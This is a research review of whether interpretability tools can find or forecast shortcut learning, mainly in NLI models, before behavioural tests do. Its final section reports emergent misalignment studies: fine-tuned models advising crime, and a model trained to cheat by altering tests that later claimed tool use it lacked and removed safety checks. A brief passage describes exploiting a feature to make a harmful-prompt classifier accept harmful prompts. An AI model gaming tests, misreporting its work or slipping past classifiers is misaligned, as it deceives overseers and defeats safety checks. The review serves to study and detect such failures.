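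Eshuijs and colleagues knew the cue throughout. They had to know that names mattered in order to swap them for patching, and in the test they looked up the score of a word they had already picked out. On reviews without planted names, the tokens HTA scored highest included the "10" in "4/10", which is a known cue, and the end of "Tarantino". The researchers suggest that the director's name may be another natural shortcut, but they did not test this by swapping it. They also warn that GPT-2 may gather information about a whole sentence at its final period, which could make the period look like a cue.

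Switching off the selected heads greatly weakened the shortcut. In one model, the average accuracy drop from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. Nearly all of the remaining drop was on negative reviews, where the Good name still lowered accuracy by 11 points.

This is good evidence that researchers can locate and weaken a shortcut inside a model once they suspect it. It is less informative about unit-level explanations, because the parts studied were attention heads and nobody had to describe a unit in words. The most important heads also differed between models. Head 11.2 ranked first for three of the four pairs of names but was not in the top three for the fourth.

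### Why planted cues may be easier to find

The results depended heavily on how often the names appeared. When they appeared in 1% of the training set, the models misclassified almost every negative review containing the Good name. At 0.1%, that name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 15 or 16 points in two of the models and by less than one point in the other two. By this measure, only two of the models had learned a shortcut, although all four training sets contained the artifact.

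Rarer names were also harder to trace. The effect was spread over more parts of the model, and the most important head no longer responded differently to planted and random names. At the lowest frequencies there was probably little or no shortcut to find, so some of these cases may not be misses. In the model with the Freeman and Sandler names, the Good name did not lower accuracy on negative reviews when it appeared in 0.03% of the data.

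The planted names are fairly realistic if judged only by frequency, since "nobody" appears in about 0.4% of SNLI pairs by Proebsting and Poliak's counts. With names in 0.1% of the data, even a name that matched its label only 80% of the time caused a drop of about four points.

The larger difference is that a planted name or made-up token has no proper role in the task, whereas *nobody* does, so an observer has to separate its proper use from the shortcut. SNLI also has many weak cues that occur together, while these experiments plant one or two strong ones. A method that fails on planted cues will probably fail on natural ones, but success on planted cues is weaker evidence that it will work on SNLI.

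### People who do not know the cue

Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays and photos of dogs. They then tested three kinds of explanation, assuming that the engineer using them does not know the planted cue. Attribution methods produced heat maps showing which parts of an image were important. TCAV, a concept-based method, measured how much a concept named by the user affected the model's answer. The third method listed the training images that had most influenced an answer.

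They compared heat maps with a similarity score, on which 1 means identical and two unrelated images score close to 0. These are the scores for the hospital tag in X-rays of hands:

| Comparison | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model, image with tag, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, image without tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
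| Normal model, image with tag, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

Guided backpropagation was best at highlighting a known tag. But on images without the tag, its maps for the two models looked more alike than any other method's, so it would have given an engineer who didn't suspect the tag the least reason to worry. All four methods also partly highlighted the tag in a model that did not use it (last row), so they risk raising false alarms.

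The other three methods would not necessarily have worked, despite the lower scores in the middle row. A heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and an engineer would normally have no sound model to compare with. TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes if the user tested for them, but gave no sign of a problem when the user tested only for other concepts. Heat maps and TCAV detected the blur poorly, even when the user knew about it.

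Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some knew which cues to suspect and others did not. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Cue unknown: normal model | Cue unknown: shortcut model | Cue known: normal model | Cue known: shortcut model |
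|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who did not know the cue never clearly rejected the shortcut model, but heat maps and concept scores lowered their median rating from 4 to 3, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. Only people who knew the possible cues and had concept scores gave the model a 2.

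*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanations of this kind may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. Neither study used descriptions of neurons or SAE features. Such descriptions might do better, because an observer can read a list of a model's features without needing an image or sentence that contains the cue. But the tag would need its own feature, and the observer would have to notice it.

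### Removing features that look irrelevant

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could find a shortcut by reading descriptions of SAE features. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

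Their method, SHIFT, starts by estimating how removing each feature would change the classifier's error *m*. A simple estimate multiplies the feature's activation *f<sub>i</sub>* by the slope of the error:

$$\text{effect of removing feature } i\;\approx\;-f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

They used a more accurate version that averages the slope over ten steps between the feature's activation and zero. This left 67 features with large effects. For each one, they read the passages from a general text collection that activated it most, and checked which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession and removed them.

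| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 "neurons" chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

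The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the label that gender alone would suggest, so 50% is ideal. Selection by human judgment removed the shortcut as effectively as selection using gender labels from the balanced data. After retraining on the original biased data, the classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data.

This is the best result here for finding a shortcut before seeing an input on which the model fails. Marks and colleagues chose the features without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Their method requires the judge to know the intended task, but not the cue. However, Marks and colleagues had chosen the gender cue and judged the features themselves, so the study doesn't establish that someone who didn't know the cue would have made the same choices.

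They had planned the same test with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. That is little evidence about neurons as this report defines them, which are the hidden units inside MLP blocks. They used the word for single coordinates of several other kinds of internal vector, including the outputs of attention and MLP blocks.

The judge's task would be harder in NLI. A feature for female pronouns is plainly irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse, but a feature for *not* is relevant to whether one sentence contradicts another. Keeping that feature might leave the shortcut in place, while removing it might damage the model's understanding of negation.

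Features can also be ambiguous when a cue always accompanies the intended signal. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a neuron in a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors. The neuron might detect doctors or men, and finding out which would require text from outside that data. Marks and colleagues had such text in their general collection, but someone who described an NLI unit using only SNLI pairs would not have it.

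### Automatic versions of the test

Researchers later automated the feature-removal test in a benchmark called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). A program switches off the features most associated with a cue the researchers already know, then measures how much of the bias disappears.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked SCR on artificial data built from 16,384 known features. He compared 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one built from the true features. At the usual setting, which removes ten features, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. At the setting that removes 500 features, better SAEs tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, scores at the usual setting fell during training for two of four SAEs.

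Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR, though *Aligned Training* (2026), from the same month, relies on it to show that a new training method separates concepts better. Because of SCR's problems, researchers should not treat a high score as evidence that an SAE has isolated a cue. These problems don't undermine the human judgments in the profession study, because SCR leaves those judgments out.

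*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with parts frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on measures of interpretability, concept detection and causal editing. Marks and colleagues did not compare their features with this kind of random baseline, so it is unclear how much of their success depended on the SAE having learned the right features.

### Features compared with simple classifiers

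In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features detect known concepts better than ordinary methods do. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, including deciding whether an MNLI pair is an entailment. For each task, they picked the SAE features of Gemma 2 9B whose activations differed most between yes and no examples, and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

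To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data and keeps the best one for each task. With SAE probes added to the options, the practitioner chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when the data had few examples, uneven classes or wrong labels.

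They also did worse than a simple classifier on most data that differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. When the phrase was translated into French, the feature's AUC fell to 0.64. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would work less well in French.

Kantamneni and colleagues then used the descriptions to look for shortcuts in the probes themselves. For each of three tasks, a language model ranked eight features by relevance, and the team removed the least relevant. This improved AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for a task based on matching questions with answers. The change of data had lowered AUC by much more than this, so most of the failure had some other cause.

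In 2026, Chanin found that a benchmark based on these 113 tasks was the most reliable of the six he examined. But detecting a known concept is an easy test for a feature to pass. In his artificial data, probes that could use 16 features detected single concepts with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE. Yet the SAEs' features matched the true ones only moderately, with average similarities of 0.56 to 0.79.

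### Cues that nobody planted

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined the best single feature for each task without looking for a particular cue. This is closer to a search for unknown shortcuts, but it found artifacts in the datasets, not shortcuts that Gemma used.

In a dataset of texts written by people or by ChatGPT, one feature distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. It fired mainly on periods and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the data and found that the AI texts more often ended with a period and the human texts more often with a space. A probe trained on these texts could do well by learning this difference and then fail on texts with the endings removed.

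An ordinary probe, which is a simple classifier, revealed the same thing. It responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text. But they already knew what to look for from the SAE feature, so the comparison doesn't show that the probe would have prompted the discovery. Counting the last characters of the texts would have been even easier, though someone would have had to think of doing it.

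Another SAE feature helped them find bad labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It fired on sentences that looked ungrammatical, including many labeled grammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. An ordinary probe flagged many of the same mistakes. The SAE feature was more accurate than the probe on the mislabeled sentences but about equally accurate overall, so it must have been less accurate on the correctly labeled ones.

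Some descriptions were misleading. The best feature for deciding whether a place was in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reader who trusted that description would have reported a shortcut that probably did not exist. The best feature for identifying headlines from the Obama years was described as detecting strings of numbers. That might be a real artifact or another bad description, and Kantamneni and colleagues did not settle which.

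Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that poor results on known concepts should not count against SAEs as tools for discovery. If someone can already name a concept, they can easily detect it by training a classifier or prompting a language model. An SAE supplies concepts that nobody had to name in advance, and a researcher can check which of them predict an outcome. Kantamneni and colleagues accept part of this. An ordinary probe gives one overall direction, whereas an SAE can separate several cues that contribute to the same answer. This could be an advantage on SNLI, where labels depend on many small cues.

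*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that supports the argument. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on SAE features to recognize prompts about biological weapons, and found that it treated a feature for academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless. They could then exploit this feature to make the classifier accept harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues still describe finding NLI shortcuts from a model's internals, without handmade test sets, as something interpretability could do if its methods become reliable enough.

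## Evidence from prediction: can internals forecast behavior on inputs not yet seen?

Forecasting is the strictest way to find a shortcut before seeing an input on which the model fails. Researchers examine a model on in-distribution data, predict which rule it will follow on a different kind of data, and only then run the test. NLI suits this approach because models with the same training and nearly the same in-distribution accuracy can behave very differently on HANS.

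### A hundred runs of the same training

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same data. Only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT differed. The HANS rows cover pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer:

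| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – passive premise | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS, subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

On MNLI, two runs gave the same label to an average of 93.1% of the pairs. The original HANS study tested a single BERT model that got none of the swapped pairs right, but another model trained similarly might have got most of them right.

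Training data statistics cannot explain this spread, because all 100 runs used the same data. A hypothesis-only baseline or a word count would give the same result for the run that scored 5% as for the one that scored 55%. Researchers have to examine the trained models to tell these runs apart without HANS.

### Two groups of models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, did this with the same 100 models. Because the models have the same structure, it is possible to average the weights of two of them, number by number. If *θ<sub>A</sub>* and *θ<sub>B</sub>* are the two lists of weights, each value of *α* between 0 and 1 gives a mixed model:

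$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

Juneja and colleagues measured the loss *L* (the error that training tries to reduce) of these mixtures on ordinary MNLI pairs. The height of the barrier between two models is the most by which a mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding average of the two models' own losses:

$$\max_{\alpha}\big[L(\theta_\alpha)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big]$$

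If two models each had a loss of 0.5 and their halfway mixture had a loss of 0.8, the barrier would be at least 0.3. The distance between two models was the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, and the models were sorted into two clusters by this distance.

The 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% on the HANS overlap pairs, and none scored above about 16%. The other 88 averaged 30.1%. The clusters were also informative when the researchers measured barriers with the training loss, so the method doesn't need a separate test set.

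*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) calls this division "essentially equivalent" to dividing the models by their HANS scores, but the match is looser than that. Scores in the larger cluster have a standard deviation of 11 points. If they follow a bell curve, eight or nine of its models scored no higher than the best of the 12.

The larger cluster also uses shortcuts, since 30% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Models that did well on the constituent pairs tended to be in the smaller cluster. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the larger cluster tend to use a shortcut based on grammatical structure, while those in the smaller one treat sentences as unordered sets of words.

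MNLI accuracy contains some of the same information as cluster membership. The larger cluster averaged 84.4% and the smaller one 83.9%, and all 12 models in the smaller cluster scored at least one standard deviation below the larger cluster's average. A cutoff at that point would pick out all 12, along with about 14 of the 88 models in the larger cluster if their accuracies are normally distributed.

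The method also did not work on RoBERTa, whose runs did not form clear clusters. Even where it works, it sorts whole models but does not identify the words or units responsible.

### Brackets that fit two rules

Li and colleagues tried to forecast a model's rule from something closer to a unit-level explanation, a description of what its attention heads do. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*. The counting rule requires only equal totals:

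$$o(n)=c(n)$$

The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones along the way:

$$o(j)\ge c(j)\quad\text{for every } j$$

| String | Kind of data | Counting rule | Nesting rule | "Starts with an opening bracket" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Ordinary | True | True | True |
| `((()` | Ordinary | False | False | True |
| `)))(` | Ordinary | False | False | False |
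| `())(` | Unfamiliar | True | False | True |
| `))((` | Unfamiliar | True | False | False |

The counting rule serves as the shortcut here, much like comparing the words of two sentences while ignoring their order. The models had one to three layers and differed in number of heads, random seed and weight decay (a training penalty that shrinks weights). All reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings.

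On 1,000 unfamiliar strings, 66 models followed the counting rule every time, and 61 of these had one layer. Another 28 models followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Two-layer models tended to follow the nesting rule, while three-layer models varied widely.

### Heads that predict the rule

The model gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, where each attention head assigns a weight to every earlier symbol. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose weights separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones ("violations") from the other positions. In the ordinary string `()))`, for example, the last two positions are violations. A head qualified if it gave all the violations more weight than the other positions, or all of them less, in at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position.

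A model that only counts doesn't need to track where violations occur, so a head that tracks them suggests that the model follows the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a qualifying head followed the rule on most of the unfamiliar strings. However, only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head. Finding one is therefore good evidence that a model does not use the shortcut, but its absence is a less reliable sign that the model does.

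Li and colleagues also compared predictors on models that had played no part in fitting them. The scores are AUCs:

| Predictor | Random split of the models | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who already knew how similar models behaved could best predict a new model's behavior from its depth and weight decay, without examining the model itself. Internal evidence was more useful when these settings were new. General statistics, such as the largest weight at the end marker, predicted behavior at least as well as the head that the researchers had an explanation for, so the forecast did not depend on understanding what the head did.

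### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads produced the nesting behavior by making every head give equal weight to all earlier symbols. Models with "violation-detecting" heads, which always give more weight to violations, followed the nesting rule less often after this ablation. Models with "sign-matching" heads, which give more weight to violations if the last symbol is a violation and to the other positions if it isn't, followed the rule more often.

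One possible reason is that the unfamiliar strings have equal totals, so the last symbol is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore gives more weight to positions without violations, which may hide the evidence that the string is badly nested. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either side effects of learning to nest or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar data.

However, the heads that worked against nesting were those that acted as sign-matching heads on the unfamiliar strings. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behavior on ordinary strings, as a forecaster would have to, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. This is partly because a quarter of the sign-matching heads found on ordinary strings switched to favoring violations on unfamiliar ones. A description based on ordinary strings would have been wrong about these heads, yet their presence still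 helped predict the model's behavior.

The ablations also had little effect on ordinary strings, lowering accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Across models, the effects on ordinary and unfamiliar strings correlated at just 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that backup parts of the models can replace the missing attention patterns on ordinary data but fail elsewhere. Counting alone also solves the ordinary strings, so a model can lose its ability to track violations without losing accuracy on them. A low correlation is also unsurprising when one of the two effects barely varies.

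For NLI, switching off a unit and testing the model on ordinary pairs could therefore understate how much the unit matters on HANS, as it would have with the three heads that Bhaskar and colleagues removed from BERT.

### The same test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the forecast with 79 larger models that turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can produce this question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary, *doesn't*, belongs to the clause about singing.

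This time, the sign that a model would follow the grammatical rule was an attention head in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of ordinary examples. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the rule on the new sentences. They made up 85% of all the models that mostly followed the rule on those sentences.

Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because they imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the grammatical rule, so predicting that rule for every model would have been right 67% of the time. The 20 models without the head matter more for detecting the shortcut. They included about 12 of the roughly 26 models that used the first-auxiliary rule. Using a missing head as the warning sign would therefore have caught a little under half of the shortcut models and raised about eight false alarms.

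Ablating these heads changed the models' use of the grammatical rule by less than one percentage point on average. The heads predicted the rule without supporting or suppressing it, so the reversal found with brackets may be unusual.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they worked with artificial tasks, hundreds of models and rules they knew in advance. They expect individual heads to matter less in larger models and interpretable patterns to be harder to find when nobody knows which rules to look for. SNLI has many weak cues that can combine, so an NLI model may not follow any single rule that could be found by examining a head.

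### Predicting individual errors

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about causes. The researchers worked mainly with one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and predicted whether each of its answers was correct. They found that the best predictors of errors were internal variables the model used to solve the task.

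One of their five tasks is to decide whether an item's price lies between two limits. A correct method compares the price with each limit and then combines the two results. The researchers used ordinary questions to find where the model stores these intermediate results. They then gave the model a question with an unfamiliar currency format and copied a stored result from that question into runs on ordinary questions that the model had answered correctly. If the answers to the ordinary questions changed as they would under the correct method, the model had probably processed the new question in its usual way, so the researchers predicted that it would answer the new question correctly.

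They compared this method, called counterfactual simulation, with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to recognize correct answers. These are AUCs for four of the ten kinds of unfamiliar input, with the best version of each method where there were several:

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price question, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
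| Choosing the right name, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Simulation did best on eight of the ten. Its lead was largest where researchers knew exactly how the model solved the task, and small on the exam, where they knew little more than the multiple-choice format.

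The two studies predict different things, so their results don't really conflict. Li and colleagues compared many models and predicted which rule each would follow. A head can help with that prediction even if it does nothing helpful in any of the models, just as a side effect can reveal which medicine a patient took. Huang and colleagues predicted whether one model had used its normal method on one input, which required a variable that the method depends on.

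Some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computed them correctly whether or not its final answer was right. Showing through ablation or patching that a unit affects the answer is therefore not enough to show that it predicts errors well.

Huang and colleagues also had to run the model on each unfamiliar input, although they didn't need to know the correct answer. Their method could identify an NLI answer as unreliable when the model gives it, but it could not forecast the failure from ordinary pairs. It would also require a known correct procedure for solving NLI. Geiger and colleagues tested one for nouns and negation, but it covers only a small part of the task.

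### The shape of a model's representations

Li and colleagues chose heads that fitted a particular rule. A different approach is to look for general signs of trouble, as a doctor uses blood pressure. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, did this for image models. Inside such a model, the images of one class form a cloud of points. They measured how many dimensions this cloud has (*D*), how widely it spreads (*R*), and how efficiently the model has compressed it (*Ψ*). With *P* classes, these measures determine how many random dimensions the model needs to keep the classes apart:

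$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}$$

Among networks with similar accuracy on the classes they were trained on, those with lower *D* and *Ψ* did worse when Chou and colleagues reused the networks' internal representations to classify new kinds of objects. This happened even though a low *D* makes the classes easier to separate. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks with lower values had come to depend on too few features, as a model with a shortcut would.

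They then compared older and newer versions of 20 widely used types of image model. The newer versions were more accurate on ImageNet, the training dataset. For 14 types, the two markers gave a clear prediction of which version would do better on a new dataset, and this was correct in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Across all 20 types, choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

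The 37% is a weak baseline because the older versions usually did better on the new datasets. Always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67%. The markers favored the older version for 13 of the 14 model types, so their entire advantage over this rule came from the one type for which they correctly favored the newer version.

The markers did not predict how well networks would handle blurred or noisy versions of familiar images, where ordinary accuracy was the best predictor. HANS may be closer to this case because it keeps the task and changes the inputs, though Chou and colleagues leave language models to future work. Readers also couldn't tell from a low *D* whether the shortcut involved negation or word overlap.

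*Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an even closer link between internals and failure in image models, with correlations mostly above 0.8. It measures how much a model's internal pattern on test images differs from its pattern in training. Because this measurement requires the test images' correct labels, it can help explain a failure but not forecast one.

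### Shortcuts that come and go during training

A forecast also depends on when researchers examine the model. In the bracket study, 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay ended up judging unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. They cannot have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it is right on only about 75% of them.

Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, when it was useful, and that the model later learned to override it on ordinary data but not on unfamiliar strings. Two results support this. Most of the one-layer models seemed to go through a phase of using the first symbol, and none of those trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded parts, still used it at the end of training. This evidence comes from the models' answers, and Li and colleagues did not find the leftover part itself.

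If the same thing happens in NLI, a model might learn early in training that *not* means contradiction, stop depending on it for ordinary pairs, and return to it for unusual ones. Neither accuracy nor ablation on ordinary pairs would reveal this. Examining the units of an early checkpoint might reveal it, although running a challenge set on that checkpoint would be simpler.

Rules can also change in the other direction. The bracket models that ended up using the nesting rule often did so long after they had learned the ordinary strings. Similarly, Bhaskar and colleagues' BERT improved on HANS after its MNLI score had leveled off. A warning based on a half-trained model could therefore be out of date by the end of training.

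Juneja and colleagues found more stability in models trained to recognize paraphrased questions. Models near the boundary between clusters sometimes moved to the better one, but those deep inside a cluster stayed there. Juneja and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this pattern to predict a model's final shortcuts early. Neither study tested whether heads or units change before the model's behavior does during training.

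### Measuring a cue before fine-tuning

Researchers could make a forecast even earlier by examining the pretrained model. Lovering and colleagues proposed in 2021 to compare how easily a probe can extract a cue and the feature that the task is really about. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies their measure to GPT-2. It uses the same count of bits as Mendelson and Belinkov's probes, called description length, which *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) introduced:

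$$\text{relative difficulty}=\frac{\text{description length for the cue}}{\text{description length for the intended feature}}$$

The probe measures the cue by distinguishing examples with only the cue from examples with neither feature, and the intended feature by distinguishing examples with both features from examples with only the cue. In one test, the lengths were 171 for the cue and 907 for the intended feature, a ratio of 0.19. In another, they were 897 and 159, a ratio of 5.64. According to the paper, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning tends to favor whichever feature is easier to extract, so the model in the first test would be at greater risk of learning the shortcut.

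For NLI, one could compare how easily a probe detects negation in pretrained BERT with how easily it detects real contradiction. This could estimate the general risk of a shortcut before the shortcut exists, but it couldn't predict which models would learn it. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models, for example, started from the same pretrained BERT, so they would all get the same score.

How easily a cue can be extracted also means something different after fine-tuning. An easily extracted cue can then be harmless or even a good sign, as Mendelson and Belinkov found with debiased models.

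### What the forecasters already knew

These forecasts all depended on knowledge of earlier failures or of the rules a model might follow. Juneja and colleagues needed HANS scores to learn which cluster relied more on shared words. Li and colleagues knew both bracket rules before they looked for heads, and Chou and colleagues chose their markers by testing many networks on new classes. After this work, researchers can forecast how another model will behave on unfamiliar inputs without testing it on them. But the forecast concerns a known kind of failure, so it gives little support to the claim that internals can reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of.

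Lee and colleagues judge four families of interpretability methods by whether their claims are testable, reproducible and predictive. They find that none clearly meets all three standards, and they rate attention as failing all three. The bracket study suggests that this judgment is too harsh on prediction, at least for small models when the candidate rules are known.

Juneja and colleagues' paraphrase models come closest to revealing something unsuspected. These models also formed two clusters, but they differed only slightly on a challenge set built to catch word-overlap shortcuts, with average scores of 0.436 and 0.424. Ordinary test scores matched the clusters better. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the overlap shortcut may not be the right description of what separates the two groups, and leave the search for a better one to future work. Collecting questions on which the groups disagree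 and looking for a pattern would be a natural next step, but it would also be a behavioral test.

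## Evidence from large language models: do features warn of misgeneralization before tests do?

Misgeneralization is harder to forecast in large language models, because training can change their behavior in ways nobody thought to test. If a model's features revealed such a change before its answers did, they could give a warning that no existing test would.

### From wrong labels to unwanted behavior

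A model misgeneralizes when it performs well in-distribution by following a rule that gives wrong or unwanted results elsewhere. An NLI shortcut is one example, but chatbots can misgeneralize more dramatically. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When they asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Betley and colleagues had earlier reported it in models fine-tuned on insecure code.

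As in NLI, more than one rule fits the training data. A model can match the examples by giving bad advice only about cars, or by playing a character who gives bad advice about everything.

But an NLI model has only three possible answers, and usually one is correct, so researchers can count its errors. A chatbot can answer in countless ways, and a person or another model has to judge each answer. There is also no fixed list of cues to check. Someone reading the car advice would notice it was bad, but it doesn't mention banks. To write a challenge set, they would have to guess which other topics the training had affected.

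### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on eight kinds of obviously bad advice, including health, legal and financial advice, and on insecure code. They gave each model 44 prompts and measured its misalignment as the share of its answers that a GPT-4o grader judged to show malicious intent or to promote illegal or unethical acts.

To find out what had changed inside the models, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations. This left ten features that made the original model misbehave when added and made the fine-tuned models behave better when subtracted.

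The strongest of the ten features fired on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Steering the original model with the toxic persona feature made it better at predicting text from the bad-advice datasets. Training on those datasets could therefore reduce the model's error by strengthening this feature, much as an NLI model can reduce its error by relying on the word *not*.

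The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the main comparison. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and colleagues had selected the feature partly for its rise in those misaligned models.

### Did the feature rise before the test score?

They then mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000, and fine-tuned a model on each mixture:

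| Training data | Share of bad examples at which the feature clearly rose | Share at which mild misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 5% | 25% |
| Code | 5% | 75% |

With 5% bad examples, the misalignment score was still 0%. This is the most direct evidence that a feature can warn of misgeneralization before a test does. It best fits the second sense of "before", since the feature's activation rose in models that gave no bad answers on the test. It doesn't address the third sense, because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on each mixture and compared the finished models. Their comparison shows that the feature rises with less bad data than the misalignment score does, but not whether it rises sooner in training.

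It is also unclear whether the models trained with 5% bad data had a fault. They may have misbehaved on prompts outside the test, in which case the feature revealed something the test missed. If they behaved well everywhere, the feature was a false alarm about those models, though still a useful warning about what more of the same data would do. Checking those models for bad answers on a much wider range of prompts could help settle this.

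A more sensitive behavioral test than the 44 prompts was also available. When Wang and colleagues tested the models trained on insecure code for a broader range of behaviors, the tendency to write insecure code was the first to rise above its normal level. A test close to the training task therefore also gave an earlier signal than the main score.

The toxic persona feature was more useful in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, for example by altering the tests that checked its code. This model scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but the feature was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. The model did misbehave in other behavioral tests, where it more often claimed to have used tools it didn't have and more often removed safety checks. Nobody had selected the feature to detect this kind of problem.

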